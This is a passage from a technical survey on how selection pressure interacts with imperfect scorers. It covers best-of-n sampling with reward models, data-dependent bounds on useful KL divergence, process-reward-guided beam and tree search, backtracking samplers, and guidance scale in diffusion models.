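One experiment moved the peak without changing the coverage. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, then scored the same answers in several ways with the reward model Tulu. When Tulu received both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and did not fall significantly afterwards. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6.0 percentage points by n = 256. Among the 1% of answers ranked highest, accuracy was 5.4 points above the average for all answers when Tulu received the question, and 3.1 points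 below it when Tulu did not.

The missing question alone was probably not the cause. With the question masked but the usual dialogue format kept, the peak was at n = 96, again without a significant fall. On GSM8K, none of the tested reward models showed a significant fall, even when scoring the answer alone. A small change in the format of the reward model's input can therefore matter more for n than a moderate change in coverage.

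### The amount of training data

Aouad and colleagues ask how much improvement M comparisons can support, whatever reward model an engineer fits to them. In their model there is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others. K is the largest KL divergence from the reference model that the operator allows, in nats. The expected gain in true reward over the reference model then satisfies

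$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from K follows from an inequality about entropy. If P is the distribution after selection and Q the distribution before, then for any function f,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{f}\right]$$

Let f be t times the amount by which a response's true reward exceeds the average. Before selection the rewards are normal, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by t gives

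$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This limit is fairly tight. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.6 nats, so its gain can be at most 2.69σ, and it achieves 2.51σ with a perfect reward model.

The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the current prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. Even a perfect selector could therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, and the same exponential argument limits its expected gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

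The two limits are equal when K is about ln(pM), apart from a small constant. A smaller K doesn't use all the information the comparisons could provide, while a larger K adds optimization pressure without more information to guide it. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow as ln(pM).

### From comparisons to a number of samples

For large n, the divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, so setting K to ln(pM) gives an n of about 2.7pM. With ten times as many comparisons, n could also be ten times larger.

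But this uses the upper bound, which no known procedure reaches. To prove that a similar gain is possible, Aouad and colleagues take a group of responses and compare every pair in it. A group of m responses has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so M comparisons can rank only about √(2M) responses. The guaranteed gain is then proportional to

$$\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

On this basis n should grow only with √M, so ten times as many comparisons would allow about 3.2 times as many samples.

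This hardly affects the height of the peak, because the gain depends on the square root of a logarithm. For very large M, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of only √2. But the difference in n is large. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound stops growing at 8.7 nats, or about 16,000 samples, while the constructed bound stops at 2.0 nats, or about 20 samples. In practice, p is also unknown.

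The theory based on squared error gives a third growth rate. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, as estimation errors often do, $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ grows as $M^{1/3}$. Ten times as many comparisons would then allow only 2.2 times as many samples.

### Testing the law

To test their theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses written by a 4-billion-parameter language model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n, up to 8,192, at which the average gold reward was highest.

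They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the height of that peak, using ten dataset sizes for each setting. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak height that each curve accounts for. In the noisy settings, they sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and about a third differed from the noiseless labels.

| Proxy and setting | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
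| 0.6B, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, best-of-n, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, best-of-n, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, tilted distribution | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than M or √M. The evidence that it grows as the square root of the logarithm of M, rather than as the logarithm itself, is weaker. The square root form, which was the predicted one, fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. For the 0.6B proxy the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fitted slightly better. The two functions have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and fitting the free constants a and b removes most of the remaining difference.

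The experiment also differs from the model behind the law. Each response in the training data appeared in only one pair. If rewards were independent, as the model assumes, one could learn from such data only which response in each pair was better, and the expected gain would never exceed 0.56σ, however large M was. The test responses did not appear in the training data, so the counting argument, taken literally, would allow no gain. The proxies improved because they generalized from one response to another, which the theory represents only loosely, through p. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so the improvement may be due as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of comparisons.

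### Height, location and the missing fall

The fits describe the height of the peak, but an operator choosing n needs its location. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, the height is α√K/2, where α is the initial slope and K is measured at the peak. A height that grows as √(log M) therefore implies a best K that grows as log M only if more data leave α unchanged. If more data also make the early rise steeper, the best K grows more slowly. The range of n is also a limitation, because it stops at 8.0 nats and, with p close to 1, the rule would recommend 12.6 nats for the largest dataset.

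The theory also doesn't explain why true quality falls. In the proof that the gain is achievable, the proxy is the posterior mean of true reward given the comparisons, and with such a proxy a larger K never lowers true quality. The gain rises with K until the comparisons provide no more information, then levels off at a K of roughly ln(pM). Raising K further only wastes computation. A trained reward model can still score some outputs above others where it has no information, and whether quality then falls, and how soon, depends on errors that the theory leaves out.

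## Search over partial solutions: beam width and depth

Best-of-n completes every answer before scoring it, even those that went wrong in the first line. A *process reward model* scores each step of a partial solution, so a search can drop weak attempts early and use the computation on better ones. The search then relies on the scorer many times per answer instead of once.

A partial solution's score usually estimates how likely the language model is to finish it correctly. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained such a scorer by having the language model complete partial solutions and checking how often the completions were right. They had first trained a scorer on a public set of human labels for individual steps, but it was easy to exploit even with best-of-n. They suspect this was because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, while they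 were using Google's PaLM 2.

### Beam search, lookahead and tree search

In *beam search*, the language model writes several possible first steps, and the procedure keeps the w with the highest scores, where w is the *beam width*. The model then writes b continuations of each, and the procedure again keeps the best w of these n = wb candidates. This repeats until the solutions are complete. The search is greedy if w = 1. If b = 1, it drops nothing until the end and becomes best-of-n, as Joo and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. Snell and colleagues use "beam width" to mean b instead of w.

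*Lookahead search* judges each candidate by extending it a few more steps and scoring the result. Looking k steps ahead takes k + 1 times as much compute. *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of partial solutions. It repeatedly follows a promising branch, adds a step, completes the solution from there, and uses the final score to update the average score of every step on the path. It can therefore return to a neglected branch, which beam search cannot do.

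### How errors compound

Every selection adds optimization pressure. Choosing the best of four candidate steps adds 0.64 nats of KL divergence, the same as best-of-4. Greedy search over a ten-step solution therefore reaches 6.4 nats while generating as much text as four complete solutions. Best-of-n would need about 1,600 solutions to reach the same divergence. For a given pool size, a wider beam selects less strictly at each step.

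Suppose a solution has ten steps, each step is right 90% of the time, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. A single attempt then succeeds 34.9% of the time. With twice the computation, the model can either write two full solutions and keep the higher-scoring one, or write two versions of each step and keep the higher-scoring one before going on. The earlier best-of-2 formula gives the accuracy of both methods, applied once for full solutions and ten times for individual steps.

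| How often a good candidate outscores a bad one | Best-of-2 | Choosing between two at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 76%, for steps and for finished solutions | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| 55% for steps, 80% for finished solutions | 48.5% | 38.5% |
| 40%, for steps and for finished solutions | 30.3% | 28.5% |

Repeated selection compounds the gains from accurate scores as well as the harm from inaccurate ones. With the same computation, searching step by step works better than best-of-2 if the scorer is as reliable on steps as on finished solutions, but worse if the scorer is much less reliable on steps.

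Joo and Klabjan prove a general version of this for greedy search. The search succeeds only if it keeps a viable path (one that can still reach the right answer) at every step, so the chances of keeping one at each step multiply. If each step has at least a 3% risk of losing the path, at most 54% of 20-step searches keep one to the end. A beam of width w is more tolerant of individual scoring errors because it fails only if at least w bad candidates outscore all the viable ones, while greedy search fails if one does.

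### Precedents in games and translation

The same problem arose decades earlier in game-playing programs. Such a program looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with an imperfect evaluation function, and works back from those scores to choose a move, assuming both players choose well. Deeper search usually helps, but *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) describes a large class of games and evaluation functions for which deeper search makes a correct move less likely. In Abramson's experiment, this happened when the evaluation function recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognized them at various levels.

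According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), lookahead pathology, where deeper search leads to worse decisions, is strongest when there are many possible moves, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluation function has few distinct values. It is uncommon in real games, though some chess sub-games show it. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that looking one step ahead is enough for optimal play when the values are exact. With approximate values, a larger search usually helps but is not guaranteed to.

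Machine translation shows more clearly that a beam can be too wide. Translation programs use beam search to look for the output with the highest probability under the model, so the proxy reward is that probability. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that the best beam widths were mostly between 30 and 50 and that wider beams lowered quality, mainly because the translations became shorter. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) found that quality began to decline at widths of only 5 or 10.

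In a Russian–English test in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by more than 20 points. At that width, 37.3% of the translations were empty. The model gave too much probability to very short outputs, which a narrow beam had failed to find. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compares relying on a narrow beam in this way to fighting fire with fire. Adding a tuned reward for each word removed most of the decline. The corrected system with a beam of 1,000 scored 0.8 points above the uncorrected one with a beam of 10, so correcting this one error in the score raised the limit on useful beam width.

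### Beam search on maths problems

Snell and colleagues compared beam search and best-of-n on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, using up to 256 generations per problem. Beam search was much better with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended below best-of-n. The results depended on how hard the problems were, which they measured by how often the language model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On the easiest two-fifths of problems, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. On the next two-fifths, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

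They suggest that on easy problems the scorer is already mostly right, so stronger search mainly amplifies its quirks. Some solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Choosing the method by problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with 16 generations instead of 64, not counting the computation needed to estimate difficulty.

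This comparison doesn't show that ordinary best-of-n is safe at 256 samples. Both methods added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total. This works partly like a vote, so one overrated solution does less damage. The vote may also help independent solutions more than beam search solutions, because the latter often share their early steps.

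In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) counted a problem as solved if any returned solution was correct, so they didn't have to choose a final one. On GSM8K with a process reward model, beam search was over 20 percentage points ahead of independent sampling when each returned one solution, but about five points behind when each returned 32. Beam search still improved as it returned more solutions, but more slowly than independent sampling. In a separate test, they kept eight partial solutions at each step and increased only the number of candidates. The results stopped improving and sometimes fell.

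To find out why searches failed, they examined a setting that kept eight of 64 candidates. In 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and dataset, the search had discarded every viable path at some step. They counted a path as viable if at least one of 4 or 16 trial completions reached the right answer, so some of the discarded paths had only a small chance of success. Drawing the eight survivors at random with softmax weights, as in soft best-of-n, instead of taking the top eight raised the share of selections that kept a viable path by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On problems of a difficulty level missing from the scorer's training data, even a nearly uniform draw raised that share by 11.2 points over taking the top eight.

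Yu, Li and Wang found that beam search fell furthest behind independent sampling on hard problems, while Snell and colleagues found that it lost accuracy on easy ones. The two studies used different measures. On hard problems, 32 independent attempts often include a correct solution, but a system that returns a single answer still has to select it.

Other comparisons show smaller differences. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of maths problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, and the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the reward model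 sometimes failed to pick a correct solution even when it only had to choose among finished ones.

Joo and Klabjan tested two small language models on four maths benchmarks, using the same process reward model for both. Raising the budget from 16 to 64 candidates and the beam width from 4 to 16 improved beam search in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, though by only 0.1 percentage points in one. With 64 candidates, beam search beat best-of-n on all four benchmarks with Phi-3.5-mini but on none with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

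Beam search also depends on what the scorer measures. A score for the chance of eventual success reflects both the latest step and everything before it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a step from one partial solution lowers the chance of success by five percentage points and a step from another raises it by 20, but the beam keeps the first because it started from a better position. The paper adds a score for progress, measured by how much the step changes a second model's chance of success. Beam search with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an ordinary reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient with computation. Searching over partial solutions can therefore clearly beat choosing among finished ones when the step scores are good enough.

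### A formula for the largest useful pool

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how many candidates to select from. They assume that exactly one of the n candidates is correct, that its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and that each candidate's score equals its true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

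The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise, which averages zero. The best-scoring incorrect candidate has the luckiest of n − 1 draws, which for large n averages about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

This is the winner's curse applied to the incorrect candidates. When the overestimate exceeds Δ, the best incorrect candidate has a higher expected score than the correct one. Setting the two equal gives the predicted largest useful pool:

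$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit depends heavily on the quality of the scorer: it is 2.6 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, about 16 when it is 2.33, and about 3,000 when it is 4. In the experiments, a beam search of width w generates w continuations of each of its w partial solutions, so n = w² and a limit of 16 candidates corresponds to a width of 4.

The experiment tested three language models on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects. The two scorers were a process reward model and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the language model itself. Lower perplexity earned a higher score. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly at each beam width.

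| Model and scorer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 | −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
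| Mistral-7B, process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 | +8.9 |

With the process reward model, every language model did best at the largest width tested. Mistral's dip at width 3 is smaller than its standard error of 3.6 points, so the experiment found no turning point for this scorer. Wider beams required too much computation to test, since width 4 already took about a week per subject and random seed. The declines with perplexity are also uncertain. Llama's standard errors are 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4, so its fall is about 1.5 combined standard errors. Those errors include differences between subjects, so comparing widths within each subject might give a clearer result.

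The results show that a better scorer makes wider search worthwhile, but they hardly test the formula. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ. They inferred a limit of one for perplexity and at least four for the process reward model from the same results the formula was supposed to predict. They also examined 25 questions that width 1 answered correctly and width 4 did not, and found that the wider search had consistently chosen higher-scoring paths. But a search for high scores would tend to choose such paths on questions it gets right too.

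### Why the formula does not explain a fall

The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however large the pool is. A random pick would then be correct 25% of the time with a pool of four, but only 1% of the time with a pool of 100. This amounts to assuming that the language model's samples get less accurate on average as it draws more of them.

Suppose instead that each candidate is correct with a fixed probability p. A larger pool then contains more correct candidates, and the highest-scoring of these also tends to have an error that raises its score. The table shows how often the highest-scoring candidate overall is correct under each assumption, for Δ/σ = 1 and p = 25%.

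| Pool size n | One correct candidate in the pool | Each candidate correct with probability 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 45% |
| 16 | 26% | 64% |
| 100 | 8% | 80% |

The formula gives a limit of 2.6 candidates for both columns, but accuracy in the second column is still rising at 100. There, as in the earlier example with normal noise, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct, so a larger pool never makes a single selection worse. This also holds when greedy search repeats the selection, because a larger pool that makes each step more likely to stay on a viable path also raises the product of those probabilities over all steps.

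Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is pessimistic and describe the limit as a lower bound on the safe width. Search may therefore keep helping beyond the limit, so the formula can't predict where quality starts to fall. Joo and Klabjan's theory calls for the same caution. With equal, independent noise and a constant quality gap, the good candidates added by a larger pool outweigh the added bad ones that might score well by chance.

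A fall therefore needs another cause. The scorer may systematically give high scores to some bad steps, as perplexity could if the model is more confident in fluent but wrong reasoning. A fall can also happen if scores are simply noisier for incorrect candidates than for correct ones. Suppose correct and incorrect candidates are equally common, and their scores are normally distributed with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. A candidate that scores 3 is then correct with odds of 1.5 to 1, but one that scores 6 is incorrect with odds of about 60 to 1. A pool has to be large before it is likely to contain a score that high. The empty translations and one-step maths solutions fit the first explanation better, because they share a recognizable flaw that the score rewarded.

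### Depth as a separate setting

Beam width sets how many partial solutions each selection keeps. Depth determines how many selections there are and how far each scored step is from the end of the solution. Early steps are harder to judge. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search therefore makes its earliest choices using the least reliable scores, and it cannot undo them.

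Cinquin and colleagues found that raising the number of candidates per step in greedy search from 6 to 20 did not improve average accuracy, which went from 71.6% to 71.2%. Monte Carlo tree search, which relies only on the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches.

Looking further ahead should help with this problem, because the scorer then judges a point closer to the end. But when Snell and colleagues tested lookahead of one and three steps, it generally did worse than the other methods with the same number of generations. At that number, looking three steps ahead leaves only a quarter as many candidates, which may explain the worse results. Snell and colleagues mention the extra generations that lookahead uses, but they also blame stronger exploitation of the scorer. Comparing lookahead depths with the same number of candidates would help separate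 the two explanations.

Selecting less often also reduces depth without shortening the solution. An operator can let the model write several steps before each selection. Best-of-n is the extreme case, with one selection at the end. In the ten-step example, choosing among four candidates every five steps would apply 1.3 nats instead of 6.4 for the same amount of generated text.

### Backtracking with imperfect scores

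A search that can undo earlier choices is less exposed to early mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies this for sampling from a tilted distribution. An ideal scorer would give each partial answer the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the reference model's completions of it, where r is the final score and λ is the inverse temperature. Choosing each step with probability proportional to its reference probability times this average for the resulting partial answer would reproduce the tilted distribution exactly.

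Small errors in the values can ruin this. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely, and the target is a random string without any c. Suppose the scorer overvalues every partial string ending in a by 10%. The strings still contain no c, but each letter is a with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the target is then about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters and about 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, for strings of 10,000 letters.

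The VGB algorithm moves both ways through the tree of partial answers. At each move, it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise, it either adds a step or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a step is the step's reference probability times the estimated value of the result, and the weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current partial answer. VGB can therefore delete a step that looked good when it was added if later scores are low.

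These weights make errors in the intermediate values cancel. In the long run, the walk spends time at each finished answer in proportion to its reference probability times its final weight, $e^{\lambda r}$. Wrong intermediate values affect only how long the walk takes to settle. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, the number of moves needed to settle grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Getting a finished answer can raise this to about the cube, because the walk often stops at an unfinished one, but a small change to the algorithm brings it back to roughly the square.

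In the experiments by Rohatgi and colleagues, outputs usually matched the target better with backtracking. For example, when a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 with backtracking and 92.2 without it. Most of the improvements required more computation, and the tasks were small. Backtracking corrects only the errors that step scores introduce. If the final score overrates some answers, the algorithm returns them as often as they occur in the tilted distribution, so the operator still has to choose λ.

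### Guarantees for beam search

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a beam search that selects which partial answers to keep using the language model's own probabilities, estimated from samples. It uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers.

If the reference model gives the right next token a probability of at least 1/C at every step, the number of samples ordinary beam search needs per partial answer can grow in proportion to C². Rare tokens that happen to appear in the sample look more probable than they are and crowd out the right path. If beam search discards tokens that appear too rarely, the number grows only roughly in proportion to C, with other quantities held fixed.

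Beam search improves on best-of-n mainly for long answers. If the right token has an 80% probability at each of 100 steps, the model writes the whole right answer about once in 4.9 billion attempts, so best-of-n would need billions of samples. The bound on the number of tokens that beam search samples grows with the cube of the answer's length instead of exponentially.

More search does not reduce the reward model's error, however. He and colleagues bound the regret by the chance of losing the right answer during the search plus a term for the final choice. Apart from the reward model's error on the right answer itself, that term is

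$$2\sqrt{\bar{C}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is one divided by the probability of the whole right answer and ε is again the reward model's root-mean-square error. Neither more samples nor a wider beam makes this term smaller. In the 100-step example it equals about 140,000ε, so the bound says nothing unless ε is below about seven in a million. They also construct cases in which the regret really is of this order.

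The guarantee also assumes that, at every length, the beginning of the right answer is clearly more probable than any other beginning of that length. So after a correct beginning, the right token is always the most probable next token. With the exact probabilities, always writing the most probable token would find the right answer without a beam or reward model. The guarantee therefore does not cover problems where the right approach looks unlikely at first.

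## Guidance scale in diffusion models and guided decoding

Beam search and tree search choose among steps that a model has already proposed. Diffusion models, which generate most synthetic images, can also be steered by changing each step slightly. Engineers train such a model by adding noise to real images and teaching a network to predict the noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats this for about ten to 1,000 steps. The network's prediction gives a direction s(x), the change to the noisy image x that raises its log-probability fastest. A standard sampler then computes

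$$x_{\text{next}} = \frac{x + \beta\, s(x)}{\sqrt{1-\beta}} + \sqrt{\beta}\, z$$

where β sets the step size and z is fresh random noise. Guidance adds a steering term to s(x), and the *guidance scale* multiplies that term.

### Three steering terms

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021. It needs a classifier that can recognize objects in noisy images. To make a picture of class c, such as a malamute, the sampler replaces s(x) with

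$$\tilde{s}(x) = s(x \mid c) + w\,\nabla_x \ln p(c \mid x)$$

Here s(x | c) is the direction from a model that receives the class as an input, and p(c | x) is the classifier's probability for that class. The proxy reward is the logarithm of this probability, so it rises whenever the classifier becomes more confident. In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) ran a one-dimensional test in which they changed only the classifier and kept the diffusion model and starting noise fixed. The samples followed entirely different paths. With a linear classifier and a scale of 1, a substantial share ended up in the wrong class.

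Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the separate classifier. They hid the class label at random during training, so that one network learned to predict both with and without it. The steering term is the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = s(x \mid c) + w\,\left[s(x \mid c) - s(x)\right]$$

By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals the gradient of ln p(c | x) if both predictions are exact. This implicit classifier is the imperfect score here, and it contains the errors of both predictions. If those errors were independent and equally large, a scale of w = 4.5 would make the combined error about seven times that of a single prediction. Some of the errors probably cancel, since the same network makes both predictions.

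Many papers use ω = 1 + w as the scale, so ω = 1 means no guidance. A scale of 0.3 in one paper can therefore be the same as 1.3 in another.

Reward-gradient guidance uses a reward model r, such as ImageReward, which predicts people's preferences among images. The reward applies to finished images, so the sampler has to estimate how the current noisy image will turn out. It simulates k possible finished images $\hat{x}_1, \ldots, \hat{x}_k$ and uses

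$$\tilde{s}(x) = s(x) + \nabla_x \ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\lambda r(\hat{x}_i)}\right)$$

When the method simulates one image, the steering term is λ times the gradient of that image's reward. The method would sample from the tilted distribution if it simulated infinitely many images.

The reward model's errors can be large. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), the old generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 can outscore the much stronger GPT-Image-2 when Stable Diffusion is prompted for an "attractive" face and GPT-Image-2 for an "unattractive" one.

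### The scale in one dimension

Both classifier methods aim at a density proportional to the conditional density raised to the power 1 + w, divided by the unconditional density raised to the power w. Suppose each image is a single number. Images of the requested class follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and all images together follow one with mean 0 and variance 4. The target is then also normal, with

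$$\text{mean} = \frac{1+w}{1+0.75w}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1+0.75w}$$

At w = 4, the mean has moved from 1 to 1.25 and the variance has fallen from 1 to 0.25. As w grows, all outputs approach 4/3, where the classifier is most confident, although the average image of the class is at 1.

Practical samplers only approximate this target, because the formula sharpens the distribution at each noise level separately, which is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution of finished images. The example is simple enough to solve exactly for a sampler that makes perfect predictions, takes infinitely small steps and adds no fresh noise.

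| Scale w | Target mean | Target variance | Sampler mean | Sampler variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 1.38 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.004 |

The sampler overshoots even the point where the classifier is most confident, and its outputs become nearly identical.

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, found the same two errors in reward-gradient guidance. They studied normally distributed outputs and a reward equal to minus the squared distance from a chosen point. With a variance of 1 and λ = 2, the tilted distribution moves the mean 80% of the way to that point and leaves a variance of 0.2. Under their formulas, guidance with one simulated image moves the mean 128% of the way and leaves a variance of 0.018. Simulating more images helps slowly, because the distribution produced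 with k images differs from the one-image result by at most about the square root of ln k.

They call this reward hacking, meaning that outputs gain reward but no longer follow the intended distribution. The reward in their example is correct, so the error comes from the sampler. An operator who sets λ therefore gets more optimization pressure than the tilted distribution with the same λ would apply.

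### Inception Score and FID

Image researchers usually measure the effect of the scale with two statistics based on Inception, a classifier of photographs. The Inception Score compares the classifier's label probabilities for each image, p(c | x), with their average over all generated images, p(c):

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\right)\right]\right)$$

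The Inception Score is high when an image classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. It therefore rewards much the same thing as the guidance term, and behaves more like a second proxy reward than a measure of true quality.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It takes the features that Inception computes for each image, and finds their mean m and covariance Σ for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g):

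$$\text{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. FID depends on both the fidelity and the diversity of the images, so a thousand copies of one flawless photograph would have a poor FID. The guidance scale that minimizes FID is therefore not the one at which individual images look best.

The one-dimensional example shows how FID can reach a minimum at an intermediate guidance scale. Suppose real images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while the unguided model's outputs are slightly too spread out, with a standard deviation of 1. In one dimension, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the sampler reproduces its target distribution exactly, FID falls from 0.040 at w = 0 to 0.011 at w = 0.5, then rises to 0.153 at w = 4. Guidance reduces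 the excess spread but also shifts the mean, and the best scale balances these two effects.

Ho and Salimans measured both statistics on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 50,000 generated images for each guidance scale. These results are for images of 128 by 128 pixels, generated in 256 steps.

| Scale w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
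| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID was best at w = 0.3. At w = 1 it was already worse than without guidance, while the Inception Score kept rising. At 64 by 64 pixels, FID was best at w = 0.1. Images at high guidance scales were less varied and had saturated colours, but Ho and Salimans also found that each looked more faithful to its class. The rise in FID is therefore weaker evidence of overoptimization than a fall in accuracy on arithmetic problems would be.

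### Sweeps on text and with reward models

Text can be scored with a measure that depends less on diversity. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a diffusion model to paraphrase questions and compared its outputs with human paraphrases using BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation. BLEU rose as the guidance scale ω increased from 1, peaked at 2.5 and then dropped. Repeated outputs for the same question became more alike as ω increased. The model received the length of the reference paraphrase, which inflates BLEU, but it had this advantage at every scale.

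The clearest drop in quality from overly strong reward gradients comes from image reconstruction, where the sampler restores a damaged image and researchers can compare the result with the original. *Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction* (2025) found the best balance at a gradient scale of about 0.5, which consistently improved one measure and kept the others in the same range. A scale of 1.6 often worsened two measures of similarity to the original, PSNR and SSIM, and introduced visible artefacts. The results were more sensitive to the scale when the sampler took few steps.

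*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) found no such fall in a sweep of guidance strengths with the image generator SD3-Medium. The targeted rewards generally rose with guidance strength. CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ, two networks that rate image quality without a reference image, scored the guided images above the baseline, but their ratings levelled off at higher strengths. Image quality may have stopped improving, or the networks may have failed to detect defects that a person would notice.

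This second possibility matters because some supposedly independent measures favour strong guidance. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that the score from the preference model HPS v2 rose from 31.45 at ω = 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, even though image quality had begun to degrade. ImageReward scores also rose over this range across a larger set of prompts. The paper argues that people like vivid colours and images that match the prompt, so models trained on their choices also give higher scores to the oversaturated colours that strong guidance produces.

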